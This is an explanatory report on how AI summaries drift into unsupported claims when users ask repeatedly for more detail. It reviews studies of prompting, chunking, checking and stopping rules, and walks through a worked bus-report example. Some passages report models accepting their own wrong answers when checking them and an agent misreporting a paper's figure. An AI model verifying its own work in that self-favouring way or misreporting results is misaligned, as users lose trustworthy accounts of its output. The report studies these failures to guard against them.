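The attention view would lose support if four rounds with a corrected history did as well as a single request, and if adding a second copy of the report made no difference. The view that errors carry forward would fail if planted errors reappeared without causing new ones.

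Testing the training view requires a separate run, because a target length forces the model to keep writing. In this run, the researchers would set no target and keep typing "more detail" until well after the summary had covered every listed fact. If models regularly replied that the report contained nothing more, the view would be wrong about those models. If they kept writing, the researchers could repeat the run with a model trained to stop once it had covered the facts, and see how many unsupported claims disappeared.

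## Ways of asking that keep a longer summary faithful

Users can change their request, though not how a model was trained or where its attention goes. A request for "more detail" doesn't limit the subject, the length or where the detail should come from, and each method below adds one of these limits. Researchers have tried most of these methods only on single summaries, so their effect on a summary that a user expands several times is partly inferred.

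### More facts in the same space

In the Chain of Density method, a model repeatedly adds detail to a summary without making it longer. Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Dense*, gave GPT-4 a news article and a single prompt that produced five versions of a summary. The first version was deliberately vague and padded to about 80 words. Before writing each later version, GPT-4 listed one to three "entities", such as names, that were in the article but missing from the previous version. It then rewrote the summary at the same length to include them, cutting padding and combining sentences without dropping earlier details. It could add fewer entities if there wasn't enough room.

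For the bus report, a similar request would be:

> Name up to three facts from the report that this summary leaves out. Rewrite the summary at its present length to include them, and keep the facts it already has. If they don't all fit, add fewer.

Four of the researchers then chose the best version for each of 100 articles. GPT-4 also rated how well the article supported each version, on a scale from 1 to 5.

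| Version | Length (tokens) | Entities | First-choice votes | GPT-4's support rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 8.3% | 4.96 |
| 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 30.8% | 5.00 |
| 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 23.0% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 22.5% | 5.00 |
| 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 15.5% | 4.97 |

Version two won the most votes, but 61% went to later versions. (According to the paper's text, version one got the most votes from three of the four voters, which conflicts with its table.) The voters agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

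These votes measure preference, and a reader may prefer a summary that contains an invented detail. The only measure of faithfulness was GPT-4's rating of its own summaries, which stayed so close to the maximum that it could hardly have shown a decline. Nobody checked the added details claim by claim, or compared the method with letting the summary get longer.

Still, the method should help if drift begins when reliable material runs out. Twelve entities are unlikely to exhaust a news article, and the model has to return to the source to list the missing ones. But compression can also introduce errors. To save words, a model might join November's cancellations and December's fall in trips into one sentence that implies the first caused the second.

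Later work gives little reason to expect large gains in faithfulness from elaborate prompts. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested eight prompting methods with GPT-4.1 on eight collections, including news, scientific papers and book chapters. One method was a step-by-step prompt that drew partly on Chain of Density. The elaborate methods often produced summaries closer to human-written ones, but many had low or middling scores on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness. A plain request scored better than average, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, scored best. Yuan and Zhang also found that judge models rated faithfulness higher than human readers did, which is another reason to doubt GPT-4's near-perfect ratings.

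Across the 12 methods and models, those whose summaries were closer to human ones tended to have lower AlignScores (correlation −0.69). Differences between GPT-4.1 and the three reasoning models probably explain part of this correlation. Mujahid and colleagues showed that AlignScore penalises paraphrase, so it may also underrate methods that reword the source more.

### Summarising by parts and merging

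Yang and colleagues compared four ways to reduce the drop in faithfulness at the end of long summaries, using Llama 3.1 8B and Wikipedia articles of about 7,000 tokens. BooookScore cuts the source into pieces of 2,048 tokens, has the model summarise each piece, and merges the results in stages. MInference processes long inputs faster by computing only part of the attention. LongWriter is a version of Llama trained further on long texts, and AdaCAD gives the source more influence over the choice of each word.

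The table gives MiniCheck's faithfulness scores. Sensitivity is again the number of points by which the last fifth falls below the rest.

| Method | First four parts | Last part | Sensitivity | All five parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 | 0.72 |
| Parts and merging | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| MInference | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 | 0.75 |
| LongWriter | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 | 0.75 |
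| AdaCAD | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 | 0.77 |

Merging nearly removed the drop at the end. AdaCAD's sensitivity rose to 15.8 only because its earlier parts improved while the last did not. Its average over all five parts matched merging's.

The differences are less certain than the table suggests. In the paper's main results, unaided Llama's long summaries of 7,000-token articles had a sensitivity of 6.5 and an average faithfulness of 0.82 over the five parts. That average differs from the one in the table by 10 points, more than twice the gain from any remedy. The lower sensitivity of MInference and LongWriter could easily be due to chance. The evidence is strongest for merging, but it is still thin because it comes from one small model and one kind of article.

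A user can follow the same procedure by hand, pasting in a few pages at a time:

> Summarise these three pages in about 150 words. Use nothing from outside them.

After the model summarizes the last pages, the user asks it to combine the partial summaries, remove repetition and keep every figure. The method fits the attention view, because each partial summary is short and close to its source text. It also makes the model cover the middle of the document.

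Merging takes extra time and reduces accuracy somewhat. The bus report would need four pieces and at least five requests. In the merging step, the model receives only the partial summaries, so it cannot check them against the report and correct their mistakes. It may also miss facts that span several pieces. If two pieces each describe half the routes, neither partial summary can state that every route except Route 7 gained passengers. Yuan and Zhang used a variant that supplies the whole document again at the final step, which avoids both problems but requires the model to process the document twice. Another option is to leave the partial summaries unmerged, under separate headings.

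Nor does the method create more material, so a 60-claim summary of the bus report could still be at most 67% faithful.

### Sending the model back to the source

#### Naming a subject or section

A request can name the part of the source that the user wants to know more about:

> What did the section "Results by route" report about each route? Answer in a separate paragraph, using only that section, and leave the summary unchanged.

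Naming a section in the request should help when a model has missed part of the document. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) describes how models underuse the middle of long inputs. A section title directs the model to a passage it might otherwise skip. It also makes clear whether "more detail" means more of the report or more about buses in general.

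The approach is plausible but untested as a remedy for drift. Models also do not always stay within the part they are asked for. *Sci2Pol* (2025) asked models to write particular sections of policy briefs from scientific papers. Some put methods in the findings or recommendations in the description of the problem, and some added stock explanations with no basis in the paper. The research agents that Chen and colleagues tested usually added the item a user named but damaged other text, which is why the sample request asks for a separate paragraph. The subject should come from the document's headings, because models will often write about a topic that the source never mentions.

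#### Starting afresh

Instead of expanding the last summary, the user can open a new chat, attach the document again and ask for a longer summary:

> Summarise the attached report in about 500 words.

This removes any errors in the earlier versions and any attention they drew away from the report. *ConCise* (2026) gives a theoretical argument against repeatedly rewriting a summary, in the setting of systems that answer questions by searching in several rounds. Let *Z* be a fact from an early round and *σ*ₜ the summary after round *t*. If each summary depends only on the previous one and on new material that does not repeat *Z*, then:

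*I*(*σ*ₜ; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*σ*ₜ₋₁; *Z*)

Here *I* measures how much the summary reveals about the fact. Rewriting the summary can preserve or lose that information, but cannot recover it. If the model only adds to a record, the record keeps what it already holds. This argument applies fully only when the chatbot no longer has the document. It also covers only lost facts, and drift consists mainly of added facts.

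Yuan and Zhang's results provide some indirect support. In one of their methods, the model criticised and revised its own summary with the source available. The revised summaries were closer to human ones, but their AlignScores were low or middling, while a single plain request scored above average. However, a summary written afresh may omit something useful from the old one, and a long summary written in one go can still become less faithful towards its end.

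#### Quoting first

The user can ask for the evidence before the prose:

> Copy word for word up to eight sentences from the report that state facts missing from this summary. Then write one new sentence for each.

The new sentences then have a fixed supply of material, and the relevant passages are close to where the model is writing. The method therefore addresses both exhaustion and attention, and it gives the user exact words to search for in the report.

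Tests on summaries have been less encouraging than this reasoning suggests. Yuan and Zhang tested one method that extracts important sentences before writing and another that links each summary sentence to the source sentences that support it. Neither produced summaries as faithful as GPT-5's, and the researchers concluded that explicit methods in general can make a summary less grounded in the source.

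Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tried a simpler version, repeating one or two sentences of an abstract at the end of the prompt. The resulting summaries shared more wording with the abstract, whether the repeated sentences were important ones or chosen at random. The pilot used only eight abstracts, none longer than 228 words, and measured similarity instead of checking claims. A summary that copies more words will score higher on such a measure even if its errors remain.

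### Permission to stop

If training has taught a model to answer every request at length, the user can make a short answer acceptable:

> Add only facts that the report contains and the summary lacks. If there are none left, tell me so and write nothing more.

No study seems to have compared the same request for more detail with and without this permission. In the closest test, by Belem and colleagues, models often summarised absent topics even though the prompt gave them exact words for declining. Permission alone is therefore unreliable, at least with models of that generation. Yuan and Zhang's revision method let the model signal an early end to the process, but this was meant to prevent excessive revision, not to test this question.

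The wording may work better if the model has to list the unused facts before it decides, though this is a guess that would be easy to test.

### Telling the model to use only the source

Several of these requests depend on the model obeying an instruction to add nothing of its own. He, Yen and colleagues measured how well models do this under favourable conditions in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). They replaced each source with a list of short, clear claims, free of duplicates and contradictions. In one setting, the model could use any of the claims but not add others. The two tasks were answering questions about long documents and summarising news articles in 20 to 25 words.

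| Model | Document answers: claims supported | Document answers with no unsupported claims | News summaries: claims supported | News summaries with no unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 51.3% | 93.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 53.3% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 19.3% | 77.2% | 54.0% |

GPT-4o averaged 90.2% across the two tasks, and about a third of its outputs contained at least one unsupported claim. The study tested older models. Its checker, GPT-4o mini, had to find an equivalent claim in the list, so it may have rejected some sound inferences. The study measured how well models followed the instruction, but not how much the instruction helped, because it did not run the same tasks without it.

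The paper also reports that leading models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs, but in that setting the model had to include every claim on the list. Omitting one counted as a failure, so the figure doesn't mean that over 70% of outputs contained something invented.

The models followed the supplied claims less closely when those claims conflicted with what they had learned. In one task, the list credited a famous person with someone else's achievements, such as Oscar Wilde with discovering quantum mechanics. On a score that combines accuracy and completeness, GPT-4o fell from 94.0 for true biographies to 74.6 for altered ones, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.5 to 23.7. Claude usually refused to write the false biographies. An instruction to follow the source may work least well when the source is wrong or surprising. When He and colleagues added two worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4o's share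 of outputs with no unsupported claims fell from 67.7% to 63.8%.

Training had a larger effect. He and colleagues removed some claims from a list and had a model write a response from the rest. In some of their training pairs, this response was preferred over the original, fuller one for the shortened list. This rewards a model for writing less when it has less to work with. A model needs to do nearly the same thing when it is asked for more detail after using almost everything in a report. After this and some earlier training, Llama 3.1 8B's share of supported claims rose from 73.6% to 93.3%, above GPT-4o's.

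*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) describes a hospital system in Taiwan in which a model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers told the model to use only the supplied notes and had nurses check every handover, but they still judged the risk unacceptable for vital signs. They now display those figures directly from the record. The model seemed more reliable at drawing descriptions from examination reports. For the bus report, the same caution would mean copying 410 and 560 from the page.

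### Why asking for accuracy can backfire

A general instruction to be accurate may make a summary less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the stated evidence. These conclusions applied a result to a whole category of people or things, restated a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

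One prompt in the study included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The table shows what share of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. The share among the abstracts themselves was 20%.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
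| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across all the abstracts, the instruction multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Odds rise proportionally more than probability does, so Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* overstates the effect when it describes such conclusions as nearly twice as likely. For ChatGPT-4o, the share of summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65% to 80%, which more than doubled the odds, from 1.9 to 4.0, but made such a conclusion only 1.2 times as likely. The average for the six models in the table rose from 53% to 64%, which is still a bad result for an instruction meant to improve accuracy, although Claude improved.

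Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the cause may resemble "ironic rebound", in which people who try not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test this. The prompt could also have produced fuller summaries, which would have more chances to include the one broad conclusion needed to count. They tried only one wording and did not check for invented facts or new topics, so their results do not show that the instruction increases every kind of unsupported claim. Telling models to work step by step had no clear effect. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, though many chat websites don't let users change this setting.

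Instead of forbidding inaccuracies, Peters and Chin-Yee recommend having the model report results in the past tense. Utrecht University adds that the reporting should be indirect, so that each finding belongs to the study that made it. For the bus report, a request might be:

> Report what the council found during this trial, in the past tense. Keep the dates, places and figures that limit each finding.

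"Evening trips rose from 410 to 560 a night during the trial" is then a better answer than "Free evening buses increase passenger numbers". Nobody has tested the past-tense wording. It would improve the study's score partly by definition, because a shift into the present tense is one of the faults counted. It may also do little when the source is written in general terms. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, in *Generics in science communication*, found that two leading models may interpret such statements more broadly than their writers intended.

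### The bus report with better requests

All 8 claims in the user's first summary were supported. The user could replace each of the three requests for "more detail" with a more specific one. As before, each supported claim uses one of the report's 40 facts.

| New request | What it should return | Supported claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| "Quote the sentences that state eight important facts missing from the summary. Then add one sentence for each, and leave the rest alone." | Eight quotations and eight new sentences, including one stating that Route 4 gained the most passengers | 16 |
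| "What did the sections on cancellations, monthly trips and costs report? Use only those sections, and write in the past tense." | Fourteen more facts, with November's 37 cancellations and December's slight fall in trips as separate statements | 30 |
| "List every fact in the report that the summary still lacks, and add those. When there are no more, say so and stop." | The last ten facts, followed by a statement that the report contains nothing further | 40 |

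If the model obeyed perfectly, the user would get 40 supported claims and no unsupported ones, compared with 38 and 22 in the original fourth version. At the 90% rate that GPT-4o reached with its tidy lists of claims, about four of the 40 would lack support. If the user still wants to know which other cities have tried free buses, they can ask that separately, which keeps Tallinn out of the summary of the council's report.

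## Checking and correcting each version

Even careful requests produce some unsupported claims, so each new version needs checking. The best time to check is before the next request, when the new claims are easy to pick out and the model has not yet repeated or built on them.

### One round at a time

A checker (a person or a model) lists the claims that no earlier version contained and looks for a passage in the source that supports each one. The user keeps the supported claims, corrects those that the source contradicts and deletes the rest. In the fourth bus summary, the user changes Route 9 to Route 4 and deletes the sentences about shopkeepers and scooters. Other claims only need trimming. The user can reduce the guess in version three that November's cancellations put passengers off to the 37 cancellations and the slight fall in December's trips, which are both in the report.

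Checkers make mistakes in both directions. Suppose this one misses 28% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 8% of supported ones. (GPT-5's results on the sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled imply rates of about 29% and 5%.) If the user simply deletes whatever the checker rejects, the new claims in round four change as follows:

| New claims in round four | Before the check | After the check |
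|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12 | 11 |
| Unsupported | 18 | 5 |
| Share supported | 40% | 69% |

Five bad claims remain and one good one is lost. The lost claim probably draws on several pages, so claims of that kind are worth rechecking before the user deletes them.

Version four also repeats four unsupported claims from version three. Counting those, 37 of its remaining 46 claims (80%) are supported. If the user had run the same check after every round, the final version would have about 35 supported claims out of 41 (85%). This estimate assumes that removing an error early doesn't affect later rounds. If errors do carry forward, the benefit is larger.

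How clean a round is after the check depends on how clean it was before. Let *p* be the share of new claims that the source supports, *m* the share of unsupported claims that the checker misses, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects:

share supported after the check = *p*(1 − *f*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*m*]

The same checker raises the supported share of new claims in round three from 71% to 89%. If only 10% of a round's new claims were supported, checking would raise that share to only 27%, so checking cannot make a round reliable when few of its new claims are supported to begin with.

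### Turning questions into corrections

LongSumEval, which Nguyen and colleagues released in April 2026, automates both the check and the repair. It checks for omissions as well as errors by asking questions in two directions.

To find omissions, a language model writes 6 to 12 questions about the key information in the source, ranks them by importance and tries to answer them from the summary alone. If the bus summary left out the cost of the trial, the model would mark the question "What did the trial cost?" as unanswerable, which would lower the coverage score.

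To find errors, the model answers 4 to 10 questions about the summary's claims, once from the source and once from the summary. A program rates the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1 and counts any rating of 0.6 or below as zero. The consistency score is the average of the resulting ratings. Four pairs rated 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 would score (1.0 + 0.8 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.45.

The results become instructions for the next version. If information is missing, the model is given the unanswered questions and asked to address them from the source. If answers are wrong, it is given the right ones beside them and asked to change no more than necessary. It handles one kind of problem per revision, starting with missing information. The cycle ends when both scores reach a set level or the model has used up its allowed revisions.

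This design handles claims that contradict the source better than claims the source doesn't address. The source doesn't answer the question about shopkeepers' takings, for example, and the correction prompt has no instruction to delete a claim in that case. The revision tests also measured similarity by counting shared words, so "Route 9 on weekday evenings" would score 0.8 against "Route 4 on weekday evenings" and pass.

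#### How well the scores match human judgment

Nguyen and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings on seven collections. Three consist of news summaries, and the others cover scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents. They built the patent collection themselves from 30 patents and 180 summaries by six models, with three master's students as raters. (The paper gives document lengths in words, but its average of 105 for one set of single-sentence news summaries suggests that it counted characters.)

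They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. With the larger of two judge models and the word-overlap measure, consistency scores reached 0.67 on one news collection and 0.46 on scientific papers, but only 0.12 on government reports, the group closest to a council's report on its buses.

People also checked the questions and answers, and judged that 92% of the questions asked for key information but only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address. When the model replied that it found no answer, the information was actually there 12.5% of the time, so a user who deleted every claim with that result would lose some true ones.

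#### Gains, and where they stop

The revision tests used patents, two news collections, scientific papers from arXiv and medical papers from PubMed. The table shows average scores for all summaries, whatever their initial quality.

| Collection | Coverage before | Coverage after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| CNN news | 0.632 | 0.737 | 0.757 | 0.807 |
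| Daily Mail news | 0.644 | 0.701 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| arXiv papers | 0.532 | 0.586 | 0.778 | 0.732 |
| PubMed papers | 0.535 | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.796 |

Coverage rose everywhere. Consistency rose less, and for the arXiv papers it fell by almost 5 points. This looks like a small-scale example of drift, because the summaries included more of the source but became less reliable.

The paper's headline gains are for summaries that started badly. Patent summaries with low coverage rose from 0.430 to 0.790, a relative increase of 84%, and those with low consistency rose from 0.582 to 0.858, an increase of 47%. Even the arXiv summaries with low consistency improved, from 0.538 to 0.691. Part of the improvement is probably an artefact of selection, because an unusually low noisy score tends to be higher the next time even if nothing has changed. The evaluator that produced the feedback also scored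 the revisions, and no human rated the revised summaries.

Still, the contrast between weak summaries and the full arXiv collection suggests revising only when a score is low, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. They also advise fixing consistency before coverage, although their own procedure fixes coverage first.

They report scores only before and after revision, so their results do not show whether the gains level off. Other studies suggest that gains level off early. *GIER* (2025) had models revise their own answers up to five times. On a test of checking scientific claims, the share of the relevant evidence that the answers included rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three revisions and by 0.1% in the fourth, then fell by 0.9% in the fifth. On questions about privacy policies, the answers kept including more of the relevant sentences, but also a growing proportion of irrelevant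 ones. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), quality stopped improving after about three rounds of feedback.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that a model repeatedly revising its own answers gained almost nothing after the first pass, and recommends independent attempts or outside checks instead. In *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues*, summaries of witness interviews got worse starting with the second refinement, which the paper attributes partly to irrelevant details. One or two corrections per version are therefore probably enough, and a third is justified only if there is a specific error to fix.

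### The same model or a separate checker

It is easiest to ask the chatbot that wrote the summary to check it, but models tend to accept their own mistakes too readily. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that checked answers to questions about medical images. The models were more likely to accept their own answers than other models' answers, and on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong.

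*PROVE* (2026) compared self-checking with checking by another model, also on medical images. It measured how often a checker found a wrong answer more suspicious than a right one, where guessing would score 50%. Self-checks averaged 73% and checks by a separate model averaged 82%. The separate checker was always GPT-5.4, which was also the best checker, so some of that gap comes from replacing weaker models with a stronger one. But every model, including GPT-5.4, did worst on its own answers, which differences in skill between checkers cannot explain.

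A separate checker must be capable enough to find the errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check difficult mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to identify errors by stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed errors most often in its own answers, while GPT-5 missed them most often in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. A strong model checking its own work may therefore do better than a weak separate checker.

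Finding an error also doesn't guarantee a repair. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten AI agents working on computer tasks. The agents checked their work almost every time, and about 93% of the errors they reported were real. But they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they found. If a chatbot found 13 of the 18 new errors in the fourth bus summary and fixed half, 11 or 12 would remain. Deleting a sentence is easier than fixing a program, so more than half of the errors found in a summary should get fixed, especially if the user makes the deletions.

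*VeriHarness* (2026) explains why the same model can still be a useful checker. Checking one claim is a narrower task than writing a whole summary, and a targeted search of the source can turn up evidence that the model overlooked while writing. Comparing several independent attempts also exposes disagreements that are worth investigating. A user can get much of this by opening a new chat, attaching the report and pasting in only the new claims:

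> For each statement below, copy the exact sentence from the attached report that supports it. If part of the statement has no support, say which part. If none of it does, write "not in the report".

The new chat does not contain the earlier summaries, so their errors cannot influence the verdict. None of these studies tested summaries that a user had repeatedly asked a model to expand, so the size of the benefit in that case is unknown.

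### Passages as evidence

If the user asks for an exact sentence from the source, a quick search of the document will show whether the quotation is real. This safeguard is weaker than it appears, because a real quotation may not support the claim it accompanies. In the HALLUHARD tests, unsupported claims of this kind were far more common than bad references once models could search the web.

In an example from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. It opened the right paper, whose abstract gave an improvement of 2.8% on a standard score, but reported 6.2%. Anyone who checked only that the paper existed and was on the right subject would have missed the error.

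The cancellations claim is even harder to check, because a model could back it with two accurate quotations, one giving November's cancellations and the other December's lower trip count. So the reader has to compare every part of the claim with the quotations, including words such as "because", "led to" and "most". The reader also has to check the neighbouring sentences, which may limit the finding to certain routes or months.

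### When to stop

Checking removes errors after a model has written them. Stopping the model early prevents errors but also loses any true facts that would have followed. Spataru and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2024 on biographies that Llama 2 wrote from memory.

| When the text stopped | Claims per biography | Share correct | Correct claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the normal length | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
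| When ending the text was one of the ten likeliest next steps | 5.4 | 70.3% | 19% |
| When the text began to disagree with other attempts | 9.7 | 70.2% | 35% |
| At the drift point | 10 | 81.7% | 42% |

For the third rule, the model wrote three more biographies of the same person. The program stopped the main biography when its sentences matched the other three much less closely than its first sentence had. The last rule serves only for comparison, because finding the drift point requires knowing which claims are correct. It removed 92% of the wrong claims but also 58% of the correct ones. Letting the model query a question-answering system while it wrote was not a better option, since a single query left accuracy at about 44%.

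These losses are large partly because the program had to stop in the middle of a text without knowing what was true. A user who works in rounds can read the new claims, keep the good ones, and then decide only whether to ask again.

That decision depends on how much an error matters. Count each supported claim as a gain of 1 and each unsupported one as a loss of *c*. An unchecked round is worth having only if *p* is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), the threshold that Vempala's scoring sets for a guess. If the user checks the round and deletes what fails, fewer errors remain and the threshold falls:

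*p* > *cm* ÷ (*cm* + 1 − *f*)

| Loss from one unsupported claim | Minimum share supported, unchecked | Minimum share supported, with the check above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 48% |

In the bus example, the report supports 71% of the new claims in round three and 40% in round four. Without a check, round three is good enough for a casual reader, but round four is not. With the check, round four is worthwhile for a casual reader but not for someone preparing a briefing, for whom one false statement outweighs three true ones. The next round will probably be worse, because the report has fewer unused facts left. The rule is therefore to stop asking once a round falls below the threshold, and to keep the claims from that round that passed the check.

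An imperfect checker makes a round look better than it is. In round four it accepts 16 of the 30 new claims, or 53%, when only 40% are supported. If *a* is the share that it accepts, the user can correct for this:

*p* = (*a* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *m*) = (0.53 − 0.28) ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.40

People rarely know a checker's error rates, so checking a sample by hand may be simpler. Someone who checks ten of the 30 claims at random, and continues only if at least six are supported, has about a 12% chance of continuing by mistake.

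### The limits of human checking

A reader with the source can do all of this without a second model, but only by opening it. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper on poetry and environmental change. Claude got the year wrong and reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had analysed poems from workshops with two community groups and had not looked at memory.

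Illingworth noticed the error because the paper was Illingworth's own, and doubts that anyone could have spotted it from the summary alone. The precise figure made the sentence look already checked. It is unclear from the account whether Claude had the paper's full text, so the error may have come from a missing source rather than drift.

Illingworth now almost never sees invented references when using these tools, but still sees overclaiming, such as a correlation reported as a cause. To counter this, Illingworth uses a prompt that asks for the original source and exact sentence behind every number and factual statement, and tells the model to mark anything it can't source as unverified. The model can still invent the quotation, so the user has to open the source. This takes about two minutes for a figure and perhaps ten to read around it.

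Checking the 30 new claims in round four would take an hour at two minutes each. Searching a document that is already open should take less time per claim, but most people could read the twelve-page report in about half an hour. Reading the full source may therefore be the most efficient check when it is that short. With a long source, it makes sense to start with the numbers, names and causes that the user intends to repeat.

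Memory is a poor substitute for either. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. A day or two later, the participants read a summary of the video and took a test with two choices per question. One question was whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign.

*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that 83.6% of participants who read an accurate summary chose the right sign. Only 44.8% did so when their summary named the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the summary made no difference.

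SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out that the researchers had edited the misleading summaries to change the sign, so the experiment tested a planted error instead of a spontaneous one. The main fault in the models' own summaries of the videos was omission, since 19 out of 20 failed to mention the collision. The participants also could not watch the video again, whereas a person with a document can reread it. The result is a warning to anyone who read the council's report yesterday and now checks the summary from memory, because they may falsely remember that the report mentioned Tallinn.

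General distrust of AI does little to protect readers. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants ranked AI summaries below user reviews and tended to side with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants realised.

### A procedure without special tools

For someone with only a chatbot and the document, the following steps are enough:

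1. Save each version, and keep the document open beside it.
2. After each request, mark every statement that is new.
3. Search the document for a name, number or unusual word from each new statement, and read the sentences around it. If the search finds nothing, try another word or the section where the statement ought to be.
4. Correct what the document contradicts and delete what it doesn't support. Where the summary gives a cause that the document doesn't, keep only the separate facts.
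5. Count the new statements that passed. If fewer than half did, or fewer than three-quarters when a mistake would be costly, keep those and stop asking for more.
6. Otherwise, open a new chat, attach the document and the corrected summary, and ask for detail on one named section.
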